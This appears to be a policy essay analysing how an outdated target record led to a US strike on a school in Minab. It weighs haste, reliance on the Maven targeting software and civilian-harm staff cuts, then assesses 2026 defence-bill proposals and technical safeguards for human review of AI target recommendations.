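At five minutes per site, one analyst could have searched for all 1,000 of the first day's targets on a map in about 83 hours, or two weeks' work. Typing a secret target list into a public website may reveal the list. This risk hardly justifies skipping the search, because intelligence agencies can use downloaded maps and commercial images they already hold.

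The United States chose when to start the war, so it would have had time for a search that short. This is the best evidence against blaming the strike on speed alone, although haste may explain why nobody looked.

Planners might still have missed the analyst's note with another month, because it was in a system that wasn't linked to the target database and they had no particular reason to search there. A working link could have shown them the note in seconds.

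The civilian-harm reviewer is the hardest to judge. This reviewer starts by asking who is in and around a building, while a targeting analyst usually starts with its use to the enemy, so the reviewer is more likely to notice a playground. The 2022 plan also called for red teams, independent groups that look for other explanations of the evidence. Their stated purposes included avoiding the misidentification of targets. The Army opened a course to train them in 2023, but officials later told the DoD Inspector General that they had stopped funding its instructors.

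However, the programme had some years to find the school before the cuts, and there is no sign that it did. Only three of the ten commands the inspector general examined could show that they had even partly considered the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans. A team of ten also could not have studied every old target. At two hours per target, 1,000 targets would have taken each member 200 hours, or five full weeks. The team would have had to choose which targets to study, perhaps starting with sites near homes.

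Reviewers would also have needed the power to delay a strike. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center. A reviewer who finds the school but cannot get the target removed is in much the same position as the analyst who wrote the note. So the staff cuts removed a good chance of catching the error, but saying they caused it would be too strong.

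An automatic block would prevent the software from passing a target to commanders unless someone had recently confirmed how the site was used. This seems like the most reliable safeguard because it would work the same way in peacetime as on the first day of a war, but its effect would depend on how "recently" was defined. If the block measured the time since the last review, the school might still have passed, because staff had reportedly reviewed the site more than once without correcting the record. If it measured the age of the newest image anyone had examined, it would have stopped the school from being passed on as a target, because that image was reportedly seven years old.

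A block would also need a strict rule on overrides. CNN's sources described alerts that commanders could ignore, and a block they could dismiss with a click would amount to another alert. Requiring a written reason and a second officer's name would slow the process slightly. It would also record who accepted the risk, which might matter more to a hurried commander than another warning on the screen.

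By these tests, speed was at most a contributing cause. It did not create the false record, hide the analyst's note or make the images old. Haste could have eliminated the final check, and Bloomberg's and CNN's sources both suggest that it did. Reliance on Maven could have had the same effect without haste, because a planner who expects the software to catch outdated records has no reason to check again, even with time to spare. The public evidence is too weak to show which mattered more.

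### What the unpublished report would have to show

The inquiry should have had access to the people who know what happened. When it began, NPR reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers complain that CENTCOM, whose own conduct is at issue, has held on to the first version of the report since April.

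Interviews alone would not settle whether speed was the cause, because people who approved hundreds of targets may not remember one of them accurately. The system logs would be better evidence, since they could show when the site entered Maven, who opened its file, for how long, and which images they viewed. If nobody opened an available recent image, investigators would need to ask about time, training and attention. If the file contained no recent image, the problem began earlier, with the agencies that collect images or the staff who should have requested one.

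A commander's refusal of a request for more time, or an order to skip re-checking old targets, would strongly support the claim that haste was to blame. Without either, investigators could still compare targets on the same list, if analysts had prepared some of the old sites months before the war and rushed others through in the last week. If analysts caught most of the outdated labels in the early group and few in the late one, speed mattered a great deal. If both groups contained similar errors, Crootof's institutional explanation would look much stronger. The clinic on the same compound would be a useful second case if planners had targeted it separately.

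The case against Maven needs different evidence. Investigators would have to establish what users learned about the software in training, what Palantir's staff told them, and whether the missing warning changed what they did. Investigators could also compare targets that Maven recommended with similar ones that officers nominated by hand. If staff checked the hand-picked targets more thoroughly, reliance on the software probably weakened the check. If staff checked neither group, the headquarters had stopped verifying old targets altogether, and "overreliance on AI" would be a poor description of the problem.

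The alerts may be the most informative item. If a log showed a warning beside the school and then a named officer's decision to proceed, most of the responsibility for the missed check would lie with that decision. If the target-development platform raised the warning and Maven failed to display it, Palantir and the officials who specified the system would bear more of the responsibility. If there was no warning about this site, CNN's account would explain less about the school than it seemed to in July.

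The Pentagon could publish the dates of the images, the number of minutes and the wording of the alerts with the names removed, without revealing how it finds Iranian missiles. In a March letter to Hegseth, House Democrats also asked what part Maven had played in identifying the school. The Pentagon's only public answer has been that the investigation continues.

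## June to December 2026: proposals to protect the human check

While investigators were still working on the Minab case, Congress began writing rules for the kind of software that had reportedly recommended the school as a target. In June the armed services committees of both houses added such rules to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Congress treats the bill as must-pass, so lawmakers often use it for measures that might never get their own vote. Neither committee set a minimum time for checking a target or a minimum amount of evidence.

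### The House bill

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that only proposes targets. The House bill would extend it to systems used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Weaponeering means choosing a weapon and how to use it. Maven does most of these things. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that the measure would be a "big change".

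The Pentagon would still write the rules. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarises what they must cover, including approval, testing, human involvement, auditability and "rapid revalidation", which means confirming that the software is still fit for use. Revalidation would not require anyone to recheck an old target.

The provision might have helped with one failure at Minab, some users' belief that Maven would warn them about outdated records. Testers required to study how people used the software could have discovered that belief before the war. But a revised directive that only repeated the existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would have changed nothing, because commanders reportedly approved the target themselves.

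How much restrictions slow the military depends on how the Pentagon writes them. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight of AI planning tools but told the magazine that the challenge would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves. A rule tied to a measured error rate would partly address this concern, since it would relax as the rate fell.

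The directive may change before the bill passes. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that an earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and give its reasons. Congress would therefore learn if the directive were weakened, but it would need a new law to reverse the change.

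### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a more detailed version on 10 June. Most of its AI language comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang notes that the committee also urges the Pentagon in the same text to "maximize uses" of military AI.

The rules would cover both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that this means being able to supervise and stop the system, comply with the law, and "understand the operational context of the weapon system". The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, train staff to question and override the systems' outputs, and keep a repository of failures.

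A commander who understood the context at Minab would have known that children went to the building. But the text doesn't say how a commander should show this understanding, so a signature might be enough. Training people to question outputs also has limits. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after a similar lesson, but missed just as many events that the computer didn't flag.

The committee would also require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. Such records could show investigators why Maven put the school on the first day's list. They would show whether an officer had opened a recent image only if the Pentagon also logged users' actions.

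Much of the testing would fall to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. With less money and more systems to examine, the testers would face the same choice as overworked target analysts, between delaying approvals and granting them without adequate checks.

The Senate text also bans three things outright: the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. None of these bans would have applied at Minab, where the weapons were cruise missiles sent to coordinates that officers had chosen.

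### Six stand-alone bills

Senators also introduced six separate bills in May and June, and the committee's text drew on several of them. The table gives the part of each bill most relevant to checking targets, with a judgement on its likely effect at Minab.

| Bill and sponsors | Most relevant provision | Likely effect at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| RAIDA Act (Coons, Reed) | Sorts AI systems by how much human judgement they need | Small, unless the category brought a stricter check |
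| HALO Act (Schiff) | Makes a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; requires tests with civilians realistically present | Might have made that commander more careful |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Prohibits three uses of AI | None |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Sends uncertain outputs to a person for further review | Large, but only if Maven had treated an old record as uncertain |
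| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Requires the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions | None before the strike, useful afterwards |
| WARP Act (Kelly, Cotton) | Requires a study of how AI affects the skills of military staff | None in the short term |

Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive its ban on autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. This is one of the few numerical standards in the bills. It would not work well for targeting software, because a program that handles many more targets than trained staff could pass the test and still make more mistakes a day than they do.

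Just Security finds that none of the bills deals with the pace of operations. It cites Airwars' count of 17,000 targets that the United States and Israel struck in 40 days, and questions whether operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgement. It also finds that most of the bills focus on the final decision to use force and largely leave out target development, the stage at which the error in the Minab record arose.

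A rule on pace could be simple. A command with 50 checking teams, each taking two hours per target, can check 600 fixed sites in a day. Congress could forbid it to approve more than that per day, while exempting sites that analysts had checked against a new image in the previous 30 days. The command could still open a war by attacking 1,000 targets if analysts had checked enough of them in the weeks before. The school would have needed a new check to qualify for the exemption. The rule would constrain commanders more later in a war, when new targets keep arriving and analysts have no quiet weeks to check them in advance. Commanders would probably oppose it. According to Just Security, the US military "tends to balk" at restrictions on pace or scale.

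### Where the defence bill stands

The defence bill nearly failed for reasons that had little to do with AI. On 30 June the House voted down the terms for debating it, and on 22 July it passed the bill by only 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it in protest at the war in Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) quotes Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that supporting anything in defence meant "de facto supporting this war". In the Senate, a motion to take up the bill won a majority of 50 votes to 46 on 14 July but needed 60 votes to pass, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Democrats who blocked the motion also delayed the bill's safeguards, which members of their party had largely written.

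House Republicans also attached the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that act reached him. Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes for it.

The Senate can negotiate with the House without debating its own version of the defence bill. In September, the government watchdog POGO (2026) expected that the Senate might enter the talks with only the committee's text. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing separate House and Senate bills. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill, which was by then slightly later than average. Since the late 1970s, Congress has enacted the defence act an average of 45 days after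 the fiscal year begins on 1 October, or in mid-November, although final votes in December or January are common.

If the two houses do not finish before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and any successor bill has to start again. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control then. The current members still vote on any compromise this winter, but the result gives Republicans a reason to settle and Democrats some reason to wait for a bill they can write themselves. Trump would still have to sign it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

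The midterms matter more immediately for oversight. Early in the war, reporters asked Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House committee, whether a person always approved strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, adding that his plate was already full. Democrats such as Senator Mark Kelly did ask Pentagon officials what level of human involvement comes before a strike, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. The minority cannot schedule hearings or issue subpoenas on its own, but Democrats can do both from January.

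Hathaway and colleagues published their questions about AI targeting and civilian safeguards on 2 November, the day before the vote. The new chairs will get more out of officials if they ask for numbers, such as how many targets reviewers rejected in the first week of the war, or how many of the first day's fixed sites had an image less than a month old. These questions would be harder to evade than "Was a human in the loop?", which officials can answer easily without revealing much of use. The Pentagon could answer both in a closed session, and neither requires a new law.

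### Funding limits and civilian-protection staff

In June Amnesty International USA (2026) wrote to the House committee as it prepared to debate and amend the draft bill, asking for stronger civilian protection, more accountability and limits on funding. Limits on funding are Congress's strongest tool, because the Pentagon can't reinterpret a budget line as easily as a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment". But they are also imprecise. A ban on paying for AI in targeting would remove both the program that ranks an old record highly and any program that could have found the analyst's 2019 note, and it would not have corrected the school's false label. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts there is a serious case for military AI.

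Restoring the staff who study civilian harm would address the missing reviewer more directly. In an April letter to Hegseth, senators complained that the cuts had closed the entire civilian-harm office at the Joint Special Operations Command, according to Senator Luján's office. Kelly's bill would write a civilian-harm office into law, but that office is part of the defence secretary's policy staff. Protecting the school required someone at the command that was building the target list. Putting ten people back at CENTCOM would cost very little by military standards and would slow a campaign only when they objected. Hegseth, who pressed for the cuts, is the main obstacle.

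### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

One AI supplier, Anthropic, had already tried to restrict military use of its models before the war began. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the department accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to drop two contract conditions that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

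Anthropic's argument in the dispute was partly technical. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* quotes a brief that called the company's concerns "legitimate and widely recognized" among scientists. The brief judged that the best systems then available could not handle fully autonomous lethal targeting safely or reliably. The Pentagon's position also has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's directors, and a commander can hardly stop mid-operation to consult a supplier's terms of use.

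The weakness in the Pentagon's position is that a promise to do only what is lawful leaves the department to decide most of how AI is used in targeting. Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," but according to CNN, the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process commanders may use AI.

Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have protected the school, since people approved the target and Claude advised them. A large customer can also easily get around a supplier's limits. In a sworn declaration filed in June, the Pentagon's AI chief said Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven's work during the Iran campaign. A contract could still help if it covered the human check, for example by requiring the software to show the date of the newest image beside every recommendation. Palantir, which builds the screen, is better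 placed to insist on that than a company that supplies one of its models.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth's January strategy memo states the opposing view most clearly. Basumallik and colleagues quote its line "speed wins" and its warning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend.

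The memo is about how quickly the department adopts AI, not how many targets it strikes in a day. Hegseth's argument for fast adoption is reasonable. Maven improved because soldiers used early versions and complained about them, and a military that waits for perfect software would keep leaving useful reports unread. But a commander could accept this argument and still take three weeks to check a target list.

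The two kinds of speed are connected because users need time to learn what a new tool does not do, and a fast rollout gives them less. If even one in ten of Maven's roughly 50,000 users shared the belief that it would flag outdated records, about 5,000 people had a false sense of security.

The government has also set a much earlier deadline for speeding up AI purchases than for assessing AI. Trump's June memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its procurement so that it could quickly bring in the most advanced models. Under last year's defence act, the department has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Maven easily meets the act's threshold of 500 users a year. Its first assessment required by Congress could therefore come almost two years after the Minab strike. Congress also did not set a minimum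 score for systems to reach.

### Repairs to the databases and the software

Some of the most useful changes need no legislation. Linking the intelligence databases would address the failure that left the 2019 note unread. The search would take seconds, and people would spend most of the added time resolving what it finds. If 5% of 1,000 targets had a remark on file that contradicts the official record, and each conflict took two hours to resolve, one team would need 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, to resolve all 50. Agencies may object that linked databases spread secrets. A partial link could address this by showing the user only that a conflicting note exists and which office holds it.

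Blocking strikes that rely on old intelligence would cause a longer delay. If 300 of those 1,000 targets had no recent image and each took half an hour to recheck, ten teams would need about two working days. Planners who choose the date of an attack can accept that delay. In the middle of a campaign, cloud or a shortage of satellites could delay a strike for longer, so the block makes most sense for fixed sites, with a named officer able to lift it.

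Logging how long an officer spends on each file takes almost no effort, but the times can be misleading. If a headquarters set a ten-minute minimum, a busy officer could leave the file open without reading it. Recording which images the officer opened, and how old they were, would make it much harder to meet the requirement without looking at the evidence. Officers might dislike such a record because investigators could use it against them, though it would also protect those who had looked.

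None of these measures shows whether reviewers notice mistakes. A headquarters could test this by planting false targets in the queue, such as a school labeled as a military site, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security does something similar when software adds images of imaginary weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planting 20 errors among 1,000 targets would add about 2% to the workload but give only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 14 of the 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If they caught 140 of 200, the range would be 63% to 76%.

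Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, because people tend to overlook things they almost never find. But someone could strike a planted target, so the software would have to make it impossible to send one to a weapon. Until testers had proved that it did, the method should be used only in exercises.

### When a machine does the checking

Palantir's new function in Maven, which re-examines the intelligence behind a target, is the only one of these technical changes reported as finished. It could catch a building that has been converted to another use if it compares the target's record with new imagery. Comparing the record with other files that copied the same label would not reveal the change, because the files would all agree.

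It may also change how people behave. The figures below are invented. They show what happens to 100 wrong targets when a reviewer works alone and when the reviewer sees only targets the machine has passed, assuming the reviewer is equally good at catching every kind of error.

| Arrangement | Machine catches | Reviewer catches | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | none | 70% | 30 |
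| Good machine, careful reviewer | 80% | 70% of the rest | 6 |
| Good machine, complacent reviewer | 80% | 20% of the rest | 16 |
| Machine that reads the same old records, complacent reviewer | 10% | 20% of the rest | 72 |

The third row is awkward for anyone who insists on human checking for its own sake, because civilians are safer than with a careful reviewer and no machine, even though the reviewer has almost stopped checking. A critic could reply that nobody would notice if the machine got worse, and the fourth row shows the harm that could follow. The screen may look the same in both cases, with a mark beside the target showing that the intelligence has passed a second review.

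Commanders need to know how often the machine is right, and they can test a program, as well as a person, by planting errors. They also need to decide what the reviewer sees, because a reviewer can check a dated photograph but may simply move on after seeing a tick. For fixed sites, a headquarters could also show an analyst the newest image with the label hidden and ask what the building looks like. The software would compare the answer with the record and hold the target if they disagreed. This would take a few minutes per site, and the analyst would have to form a view before seeing anyone else's. An analyst shown a building with a sports field and painted walls might well have written "school" if they had never read the words "naval facility".
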